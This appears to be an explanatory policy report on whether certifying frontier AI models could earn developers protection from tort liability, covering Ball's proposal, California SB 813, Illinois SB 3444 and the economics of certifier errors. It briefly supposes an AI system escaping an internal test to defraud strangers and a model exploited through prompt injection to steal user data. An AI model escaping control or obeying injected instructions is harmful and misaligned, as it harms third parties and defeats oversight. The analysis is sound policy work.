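# Whether frontier AI models can be certified reliably enough to earn liability protection

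## What do certification and liability protection mean for a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same model may write software for one customer and help another commit a crime. When a person or business is harmed, courts use tort law, the rules under which an injured party can claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, to decide whether the developer must pay. Under several proposals, an independent body, the certifier, would examine the model or the company behind it and issue a certificate that it meets stated safety criteria. The developer would then owe less, or nothing, if the model later contributed to serious harm.

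In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) describes a detailed version of this bargain. Under his framework, a legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private certifiers that can show technical competence and independence from the industry. Developers choose whether to join. Those that do must meet their certifier's published safety and security standards and pass an annual audit. In return, they have no tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

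Ball limits the protection in several ways. A developer loses it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection does not override statutes such as consumer protection law, and it does not cover the developer's own use of a model, so a company whose system escaped from an internal test and defrauded strangers could still face a lawsuit. The certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks the standards. The commission can revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores violations, and every developer it certified then loses protection at once. Ball admits that this is a crude measure, but he wants developers to have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

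### What a developer owes without a certificate

A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and the failure causes harm. An article in Lawfare explains that a developer owes that care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Under strict liability, a developer is liable for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour who has to pay when their dog slips through a fence and damages a car, however good the fence was.

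Products liability provides a remedy when a defective product causes injury or damage, according to Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*. Courts developed its strict form in the mid-20th century for mass-produced goods, and under it a manufacturer could owe damages even after taking all reasonable care, according to Lawfare's history of the doctrine. Courts have since become much less strict in cases about defective design. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that under guidance from the American Law Institute, which judges often follow, courts now weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, a test much closer to negligence.

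US law has not fully settled which of these governs AI models. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, since no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. This uncertainty affects the value of a certificate, because a rule that presumes reasonable care helps a developer in a negligence case but not in a strict liability case, where care is irrelevant.

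### One attack under five rules

Suppose a certified model materially helps an attacker cause $20 billion of property damage, say through a cyberattack that wrecks industrial equipment. The attacker is liable but has no money, so the victims seek compensation from the developer. Suppose also that the developer was careless in an ordinary way, leaving out a safeguard that a careful company would have used.

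| Rule | What the victims must show | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness that caused the damage | Up to $20 billion |
| Strict liability | That the model caused the damage | Up to $20 billion |
| Negligence with a rebuttable presumption | The same carelessness, with enough evidence to overturn the presumption of reasonable care | Up to $20 billion |
| Negligence with a $1 billion cap | Carelessness that caused the damage | At most $1 billion |
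| Immunity | No proof of ordinary carelessness is enough | Nothing |

Even without liability protection, the victims may lose. The developer will argue that the attacker's crime caused the damage, or that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. Ramakrishnan also points out that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. If the same attack had frozen payments for a week without physical damage, much of the $20 billion might not be recoverable from the developer.

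A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care does not change the damages a developer could owe. An early version of California's SB 813 offered this protection to developers of certified models, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Claimants in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption mainly affects how much proof they need. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a case reach the jury once the claimant shows that a model has plainly malfunctioned, with no further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Under a presumption of reasonable care, by contrast, victims would probably need internal records and expert witnesses before a jury heard the case, and some would settle for small sums or never sue.

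With a $1 billion cap, victims of a $20 billion disaster can prove their entire case and still collect only 5% of their losses. They, their insurers or taxpayers bear the other $19 billion. The cap also weakens the developer's financial incentive to prevent the largest disasters, since it would owe the same for a $20 billion disaster as for a $1 billion one.

Immunity ends the claim unless an exception applies. Under Ball's main proposal, the lawyers would argue over whether leaving out the safeguard was negligent or grossly negligent, because only gross negligence would remove the immunity. Ball also describes softer versions. In one, full protection stops at a threshold such as $500 million of property damage, and above it the developer gets either a rebuttable presumption or no protection. The $20 billion attack is forty times that size, so under this version the developer would fall in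 the first or third row of the table.

Before any attack happens, a developer's safety budget depends on its expected liability, which is the sum it might owe multiplied by the chance of owing it. Suppose, with invented odds, that victims would win 40% of such cases under ordinary negligence, making the expected liability for the attack $8 billion. A presumption that halved their chances would reduce it to $4 billion, while a $1 billion cap with the odds unchanged would reduce it to $400 million. Nobody knows the real odds, because courts have never tried a case like this. But it is a mistake to discuss "liability protection" as one thing, because on these numbers the cap removes 95% of the expected liability and the presumption removes half.

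### Evaluation, audit, certificate and licence

The word "certified" in the example covers several different activities, and people rely on each for different things.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Its result holds for stated conditions. For example, the result might be the number of test systems that a particular version of the model successfully attacked, using specified tools and a fixed number of attempts. Developers use these results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and outside assessors use them as evidence for their own assessments.

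An audit is an independent examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices, usually with access to non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine a company's information security, its internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models themselves. The audits are meant for investors, insurers, business customers and governments. An audit proves less the more the auditor has to rely on the company's word, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

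A certificate is a formal statement, based on such findings, that a system has passed. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopts a definition in which an independent body states that a system "has successfully met some pre-established criteria". Certification therefore requires independent evaluation, and what a certificate establishes depends on the criteria. The people who rely on a certificate (a hospital buying software, or a court, if the legislature gives the certificate legal effect) mostly cannot judge the technical work behind it. That is why they want a certificate, and why a wrong one does more damage than a wrong test result inside a company.

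NTIA treats licensing as mandatory certification before release, so a developer without a licence may not put its model on the market. In Ball's scheme, the government licenses the certifiers, and a developer can release its model without a certificate if it accepts the risk of being sued.

In the $20 billion example, the attacker got through even though all of these statements could have been accurate when they were made. The model refused nearly every harmful request in the evaluation, the auditor confirmed that the company ran the monitoring it claimed to run, and the certifier found that both met its criteria.

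A certificate does not reduce liability by itself. A legislature has to give it that effect, and it can require the checks without offering protection in return. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the very largest developers to hire an outside assessor, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no liability protection in exchange. Even without a special rule, a developer can use a good audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

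### The case for the exchange and the case against it

Ball's main argument for the exchange is legal certainty. He writes that if nothing changes, judges and juries with no particular expertise will set the first substantive safety standards for AI, in whatever order accidents and lawsuits arrive. He adds that one bad ruling could set an American developer back by many months. Most tort claims end in dismissal or settlement, so courts would produce few precedents. Specialist certifiers could write standards in advance and revise them as the technology changes. Protection would also give developers a reason to grant certifiers access. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability, points out that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. He concludes that outside experts or government must check developers' work before harm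 occurs. That conclusion supports liability protection only indirectly.

The case against liability protection starts with incentives. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a safe harbour would greatly weaken developers' reasons to take precautions the rules do not expressly require. That is a serious drawback when nobody is sure how large the risks are or which precautions work. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm and leaves the choice of precaution to the company that knows the system best. A company that cannot owe damages also has no reason to insure against them, and premiums stop tracking risk. The owners of the wrecked equipment had no contract with the developer and no chance to bargain over the risk, yet under the cap or immunity they bear nearly all of the loss. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*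 (2024) records a related warning from The Future Society, a policy organisation, about "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability.

The case against liability protection seems stronger for a cap or immunity than for a presumption, because a presumption leaves victims a route to full payment. An essay in The Dispatch identifies a practical problem for supporters. Developers will accept certifiers only while ordinary liability is unpleasant enough to be worth escaping, so tort reform that makes liability milder and more predictable also makes certification less attractive.

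### What a certificate must do to deserve legal effect

Much of this dispute is about whether the certifier's judgement is good enough to replace the threat of a lawsuit. It can be only if the certification process detects danger. In the example, the certifier needed a realistic chance of finding the weakness that the attacker used and then refusing the certificate. If the process passes most dangerous models along with the safe ones, the developers of the dangerous models gain the most, because they are the ones who would otherwise have to pay damages.

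A certificate also has to remain accurate after it is issued. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and its surrounding software and users find new uses for it. They want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. Ball's scheme has one scheduled audit a year. If the attack came in the eighth month after an audit, the system that helped the attacker might differ in important ways from the one the certifier examined, and the developer would still be protected from liability.

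Finally, someone must be able to pay when the certificate is wrong. Revoking a certifier's licence doesn't compensate the people harmed. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a reply to Ball that accepts his basic design, proposes requiring certifiers to put up capital in advance, which could help fund compensation, and developers to carry insurance. But the sums must bear some relation to the harm. A certifier's bond of $100 million would cover 0.5 per cent of the $20 billion.

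## Which AI laws and bills have linked certification to liability?

California came closest to enacting a law that exchanged liability protection for certification. In March 2025, a state bill, SB 813, would have given the makers of certified AI a defence against almost any injury claim. Legislators removed that defence before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and left a clause that lets a court treat an audit as evidence. An Illinois bill of February 2026 would have provided protection from liability for the largest disasters without requiring certification, but it stalled in committee.

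The reasoning behind California's SB 813 is easiest to follow in Ball's proposal. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, but he writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he did not help draft any bill.

### How Ball's proposal would work

The government would first set up the licensing commission. In the federal version that Ball prefers, its members would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and people appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would judge whether each applicant has the technical ability to do the certification it proposes, and would review licences periodically. It could investigate certifiers and the companies they certify, but not write general rules for the industry.

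Each certifier then writes its own standards, tests and monitoring methods. Ball takes this idea largely from a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wants several certifiers to compete so that developers can compare their costs and methods, and so that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could have their own certifier. A developer that joins can leave at any time and return to ordinary liability.

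Ball describes this choice as a market test of certification against the tort system. But only developers choose, and they will pick the system that costs them less, even if the other would prevent more harm to third parties.

Ball limits the protection to misuse because he regards AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses its power to commit a crime. Ball thinks it would be hard to draw the same line for AI under negligence law, because liability depends on what harm a company could reasonably foresee, and almost anything people do is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He imagines someone selling spring water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything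 the drinkers ever do.

The comparison with utilities has two weaknesses. Ball acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so their protection from lawsuits comes with compulsory oversight, while his certificates are voluntary. AI developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, whereas an electricity company cannot supply power that works for everything except fraud. Ball lists resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round those refusals) and monitoring for illicit use among the tasks that only the developer can take primary responsibility for.

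Ball also objects to lawsuits on more practical grounds. Claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from the Chinese start-up Monica AI, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would be the easiest target for anyone Manus harmed, even if Anthropic played only a small part. In Hyperdimensional he adds that a developer that discovers an unlikely but very damaging risk has a reason to keep quiet about it, so that it can later argue the risk was unforeseeable. He also cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. That comparison gives little support to his own plan, because the vaccine programme pays injured people and his plan includes no compensation fund.

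Ball's main safeguard against lax certifiers is the threat of losing their licence. The newsletter gives an example in which two invented developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, use the same certifier. Ganthropic releases a model that is vulnerable to a well-known prompt injection, an attack that feeds the model hostile instructions, although a robust fix exists that needs a lot of computing power. An attacker uses it to steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. Investigators discover that the certifier had informally agreed to overlook some of Ganthropic's lapses. The certifier loses its licence, and both developers lose their liability protection. BlopenAI can move to another certifier, but Ganthropic may struggle to find one that will accept it.

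Revoking the licence does little for the users whose data was stolen. The certificate was valid on the day of the attack, and Ball does not settle whether they could still sue Ganthropic for the theft itself. They would probably have to use one of his exceptions by proving that Ganthropic had been deceitful or grossly negligent.

The newsletter version is broader than the paper's, since it would protect certified developers from all tort liability in the state. Ball also describes weaker variants. In one, full protection would stop above a threshold, which could be a number of deaths as well as a sum of property damage. Someone would have to value the damage before any trial, so Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral party to do it. In another, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would replace the safe harbour and apply to every tort claim. Ball expects that some developers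 would then decline to take part.

Two readers objected in the newsletter's comments. One thought a full exemption too extreme, because rules about process cannot cover every risk, and the fear of paying for bad outcomes makes companies look for the risks the rules missed. Weil and Arnold make much the same argument against safe harbours in general. The first reader would still reduce liability for a company that scored well with a validated private auditor. The second had never seen a safety assessment nearly good enough to support a certificate. If assessments are that poor, replacing the exemption with a presumption would not fix the proposal, because a presumption also relies on the certifier's judgement.

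### California's SB 813

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, with a certification scheme for AI. The Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. The bill's treatment of liability then changed three times, as the versions collected by CalMatters show. The changes would have affected the victims of the $20 billion attack as follows.

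| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit | What the victims would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence if the model was certified at the time of the injury | Intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Negligence, with admissible evidence that the court finds contrary to the presumption |
| January 2026 | None specified | Negligence |
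| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case | Negligence, with the audit weighed alongside the other evidence |

The March 2025 version used an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant win even if everything the claimant alleges is true. The defence was much broader than the protection in Ball's paper. It covered claims for personal injury and property damage whether or not a user had misused the model. Only intentional misconduct defeated it, so a reckless developer would have kept its protection. A company that bought a certified product and used it carelessly could also rely on the certificate.

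In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), their analysis for the April hearing, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity." They gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The staff also thought the exception for intentional misconduct would discourage companies from examining certified products for dangers, because a company that never looked would be hard to accuse of causing harm on purpose.

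They were equally critical of the certifiers, arguing that competition for developers' business would give certifiers a reason to lower their standards, and that the only penalty for misconduct would be losing their designation. Each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry. The Attorney General would have to designate at least one certifier and could not modify the plan it submitted. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including Fathom itself, were likely to qualify.

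A coalition of three advocacy groups told legislators that if an armed drone with a certified AI system accidentally shot down a passenger plane, the system's developer would owe nothing, even if the Attorney General had already taken steps to remove the certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defence was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it met an independent safety standard, and the court can decide whether the standard was any good.

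The main trade groups also opposed the bill, although some of the companies they represent could have used its defence, which offered near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective definition, and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to approve certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to build on established standards bodies and feared that the certifiers would leave out industry's views.

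McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, available only to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says he did so in response to the concerns in its analysis. The committee then passed the bill by ten votes to none.

The new presumption was weak because a claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The certificate would therefore have mattered most when the claimant had very little evidence. Senate budget staff thought the change might even encourage lawsuits and make them more complex, according to a later floor analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

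By January 2026 the presumption was also gone. McNerney had rewritten the bill so that a state commission would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would still certify models. The floor analysis gives no reason for dropping the presumption, but it quotes TechNet's complaint that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". That was a fair description by then, because certification remained voluntary and a developer had little to gain from it beyond a better reputation. The judiciary committee's staff had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive.

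Meanwhile, legislators had turned to the more basic problem of who could do the checking. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists a series of failed California bills that would have required independent AI audits. It quotes business groups who called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards auditors apply and how they stay independent. This helps explain the retreat from liability protection, since legislators could hardly give a certificate much legal force before deciding who was qualified to issue it.

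The same analysis contains the clause that survived. McNerney agreed to several amendments in response to what the staff call "stakeholder feedback", including one under which an audit done to a standard under the law would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The staff do not say who asked for this clause.

The law the governor signed is narrower still. It has no commission and does not direct IVOs to certify models. An IVO is now an auditor whose expertise the state has recognised, and no developer has to hire one. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Failure to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable.

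The Consumer Attorneys had told the judiciary committee that courts could already do roughly what the surviving clause provides. The clause may still matter in court, because it stops the parties from arguing that an audit is irrelevant. It applies to companies that develop, modify or use AI, and either side can benefit. In the $20 billion attack, a clean audit would help the developer, but an audit that had warned about the missing safeguard would help the victims.

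The clause makes it relevant that an audit followed a standard, but doesn't mention whether the system passed. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also requires the audit to follow "a standard identified under this chapter". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says the law takes effect on 1 January. If the agency uses all the time it has, the clause could be in force for a year before any such standard exists.

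### Illinois SB 3444

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), Senator Bill Cunningham's bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol, followed the protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release.

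A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that the model causes or materially enables. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

These thresholds work in the opposite direction from Ball's. In his variant, a developer loses full protection once the damage passes $500 million, whereas under SB 3444 it gains protection once the damage reaches $1 billion. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that, acting alone, does $900 million of criminal damage. Ordinary law would apply, and the developer could owe the full sum. If the damage were $1.1 billion, it could owe nothing. This removes the financial reason to take care in the cases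 where the most people would be hurt.

Whether the $20 billion attack would qualify as a critical harm under SB 3444 depends on how the attacker used the model. If a person directed each step, it would not, and the victims could sue for negligence as usual. If the attacker chose a target and left the model to do the rest, the victims might have to prove that the developer was reckless, not just that it carelessly left out a safeguard. Ball would keep developers liable when a system they are using themselves escapes and harms people, but SB 3444 has no such exception for autonomous conduct.

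The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would lead it to act, how it reduces the risks and how it protects the model from theft. It must also state "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could comply by writing that it uses none. The transparency report summarises the results of the developer's own assessments. The developer may redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets. It has to follow the protocol only until release to meet that condition, so it would still qualify on that point if it later neglected the monitoring it had promised, although the neglect might help to show that it was reckless. The publication requirements do not apply to a model that the developer does not expect to differ materially from one it has already evaluated.

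A developer with a similar protocol of its own could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The last way to qualify is through an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, including assessments of cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about evaluations of models already on the market.

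The developer's protection does not depend on what the federal agency finds when it tests the model. If an evaluation went badly and the developer released the model anyway, victims could argue that this was reckless, but they would have to prove it. The bill uses the word "certification" for a form in which the developer tells the Attorney General that it has signed a federal agreement. None of the routes to protection requires an independent body to find that the model is safe.

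OpenAI supported SB 3444, which lets developers write the protocol that earns them liability protection. The main objection to the bill is therefore stronger than the one against Ball's plan, which requires developers to satisfy a certifier with published standards before they get immunity. SB 3444 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague protocol is easier to follow than a demanding one.

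The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times without a recorded vote. On 22 May 2026 it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, according to the action history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That month the legislature passed a different AI bill, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and its description of the bill's terms includes no liability shield.

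### Other ways to combine checks and liability

SB 315 shows that a legislature can make audits compulsory instead of offering immunity to encourage them. Two federal proposals take the same approach. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act bill lists no liability shield. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, a federal centre would license IVOs. Large developers would have to retain an IVO twice a year and give it access to their records and staff. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these provisions in some detail and mentions no protection from lawsuits.

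Compulsory audits cover the developers with the most to fear from inspection, who could stay out of Ball's scheme. They also leave victims' legal claims unchanged. But they don't give developers the legal certainty Ball wants for them, because a company could pass every audit and still lose in court.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, would give developers immunity without requiring an audit. It is aimed at AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would have to publish documents describing the model and how it should behave, and would lose their immunity if they acted recklessly. Professionals would remain responsible for using the tools with care. Disclosure makes some sense in that setting, because a doctor can read about a tool's limits before relying on it. The bill's immunity is not designed for cases such as a cyberattack that wrecks equipment,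 where the equipment's owners did not choose the model or see its documentation.

European law is moving towards stricter liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds makers strictly liable for defective products, so a certificate of good practice is not in itself a defence.

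Safety rules still matter under the directive, but they mostly help the claimant. Courts consider them when deciding whether a product was defective, and they presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement. Compliance creates no presumption that the product was sound, and it excuses the maker only if the legal requirements themselves made the product defective. Member states may not cap or exclude liability under the directive, and a maker's liability to a victim is not reduced because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage. By signing the European code, an AI company could thus have gained immunity in Illinois but not in Europe.

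The directive would help only some victims of the $20 billion attack, however. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A family whose home burned down in the attack could claim if the model was defective, but the owners of the industrial equipment would have to rely on other national law.

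## How reliable would a certificate have to be?

A certifier can err by passing a dangerously flawed model, such as the one in the $20 billion attack, or by rejecting an acceptable one. Its detection rate is the share of flawed models that it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable models that it rejects. For a given set of tests, a stricter pass mark catches more flawed models but also rejects more acceptable ones. A certifier could achieve a perfect detection rate by rejecting every model, so a high detection rate alone doesn't make a certifier useful.

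A legislature deciding how much liability to remove needs to know the chance that a certified model is flawed. That chance depends on the two error rates and on the share of submitted models that are flawed.

### How many certified models would be flawed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 10,000 models and 2% of them are flawed. (There will never be that many frontier models, but the large number avoids fractions.) The certifier catches 80% of the flawed models and wrongly rejects 5% of the acceptable ones. Of the 200 flawed models, 160 fail and 40 pass. Of the 9,800 acceptable models, 490 fail and 9,310 pass. The certifier issues 9,350 certificates, and 40 of them, or 0.43%, go to flawed models.

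If p is the share of submitted models that are flawed, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that a certified model is flawed is:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top line is the share of all submissions that are flawed and pass. The bottom line adds the acceptable models that pass.

Now suppose that a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and that the law caps the developer's liability at $1 billion. Each flawed model with a certificate then carries an expected loss above the cap of $1.9 billion, which is 10% of $19 billion. Spread over all certified models, the loss looks like this:

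| Detection rate | Certified models that are flawed | Expected loss above the cap, per certified model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.06% | About $20 million |
| 80% | 0.43% | About $8 million |
| 99% | 0.02% | About $0.4 million |

Without testing, the loss would be $38 million per model, so a certifier that misses half of the flawed models removes slightly less than half of the loss. That certifier could still truthfully advertise that 99% of its certified models are sound, almost entirely because 98% of models are assumed to be sound before testing.

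The false alarm rate has little effect on the danger to the public. With a detection rate of 80%, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of certified models that are flawed only from 0.43% to 0.51%. The false alarm rate matters much more to developers. Even at 5%, 490 of the certifier's 650 rejections are mistakes, and developers who know this will press for a lower pass mark.

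### When nobody knows how many models are flawed

The 2% is a guess, so the next table shows what share of certified models would be flawed if the true figure were 0.2% or 20%, with the false alarm rate still at 5%.

| Submitted models that are flawed | 50% detection | 80% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
| 2% | 1.06% | 0.43% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 5.0% | 0.26% |

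If a legislature would accept one flawed model per thousand certificates, the certifier needs a detection rate of about 53% in the top row, 95% in the middle row and 99.6% in the bottom row. A certifier that is just good enough under the top row's assumption would be far too unreliable under the bottom row's, and clean test results provide little evidence of how common rare flaws are.

A certifier's track record would not show whether it was reliable enough, either. If 2% of submitted models were flawed and the certifier caught only half of them, 50 certificates would carry about a 5% chance of a $20 billion disaster. That certifier would probably have a spotless record for years, as would one that caught 99% of flawed models.

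The formula also treats every flaw as equally dangerous. Attackers may miss the same weaknesses that experts missed, in which case the formula overestimates expected losses. But attackers have longer to look and need to find only one weakness.

### Why economists usually want both liability and safety rules

A certificate that reduces liability replaces some liability with regulation as a way of controlling risk. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which works better. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does. It works badly when they could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. It also has lower administrative costs, because courts act only after harm occurs.

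Frontier AI developers know their own models best, which favours liability. But a disaster could cost more than a developer owns, and victims may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model, both of which favour rules set in advance.

Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither liability nor safety regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. In his model, a company chooses the level of care that minimizes the sum of its spending on care and its expected liability. Expected liability is the chance of an accident times the chance of a lawsuit times either the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. The regulator cannot tell which companies are most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. On its own, this standard demands too much of the safer companies and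 too little of the riskier ones. If liability also applies, the riskier companies have a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower.

The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives an example in which companies could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 in harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If each has $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70, and most companies voluntarily spend more than that. If each has only $60,000 and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, the best standard returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

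A legal cap on liability works like a shortage of assets, because both limit what the company can lose. If the cap is low enough, all of the safety has to come from the certifier's standard.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favour combining liability with safety regulation, but for a different reason. In their model, companies can pay damages in full but do not know how much care a court will demand. In the 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, a company that is slightly unsure takes too much care, because a small safety margin greatly reduces its chance of losing in court. A company that is very unsure takes too little, because a bit more care hardly changes its chances. The authors give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with such uncertainty, and frontier AI seems similar. A minimum standard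 raises care in both cases, so it helps only where companies would otherwise take too little. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the 1990 paper, add a mild assumption that the argument needs.

This partly answers Ball, who wants to protect developers from unpredictable courts. If the worry is that uncertainty distorts developers' safety decisions, a certified minimum can correct too little care while leaving lawsuits in place. Kolstad and colleagues also find that the minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care as long as companies remain liable, and should equal it only when there is no chance of liability. A certifier whose certificate gives immunity therefore has a much harder job than one that sets a minimum alongside liability. It has to identify the right level of care for each developer, because if it requires too little, the threat of lawsuits won't push the developer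 to do more.

Money cannot fully compensate for some harms, such as death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that the best policy for such harms may also combine safety rules with liability, at least where potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk.

### When a cap weakens care

A company that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes has less reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. A cap on liability extends this problem to companies that could have paid in full.

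Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $30 million and cuts the chance of the $20 billion attack from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs. Suppose also that a court would consider the developer careless for leaving it out, and that victims would win 40% of such cases. Without the system, the developer's expected liability is $80 million (1% of 40% of $20 billion), and buying the system removes it. If liability is capped at $1 billion, that expected liability falls to $4 million, so the developer saves money by not buying the system.

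The cap does no harm here if the certifier requires the system. But it weakens developers' incentive to take care beyond the certified minimum, as Weil and Arnold warn that safe harbours do. This does the most harm when the developer understands the model much better than the certifier does.

The cap also makes no difference to a developer that could never have paid more than the cap. A start-up with $500 million would have an expected liability of $2 million with or without it, and would not buy the system. In this example, a developer buys the system only if it has at least $7.5 billion to lose, so the cap changes the decisions of the richest developers. A start-up may also grow into one of them while the cap stays the same.

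According to Shavell, negligence rules soften the problem because a company that takes proper care escapes liability completely. Under strict liability, the monitoring system would only halve the developer's expected payments, and the developer would need $15 billion at stake before buying it. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money rather than effort, injurers who cannot pay in full take more care under strict liability than under negligence.

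Injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause can even take too much care under some conditions. One reason is that a company facing bankruptcy may spend money on safety that it would otherwise lose to its victims. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this excess never occurs when precautions reduce only the size of the harm. A $1 billion liability cap doesn't have this effect on a solvent developer, because the developer owes the same amount however much it spends on safety.

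A certificate may also fail to stop developers from releasing too many models. Shavell notes that safety regulation does not make a company pay for the risk that remains after it complies. At a detection rate of 80%, each certified model in the earlier example carried an expected loss of about $8 million above the cap. A developer expecting a $5 million profit would still release the model. Ordinary negligence law has the same weakness when the developer has taken reasonable care, but a cap extends that weakness to careless developers.

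### When protection is worth its errors

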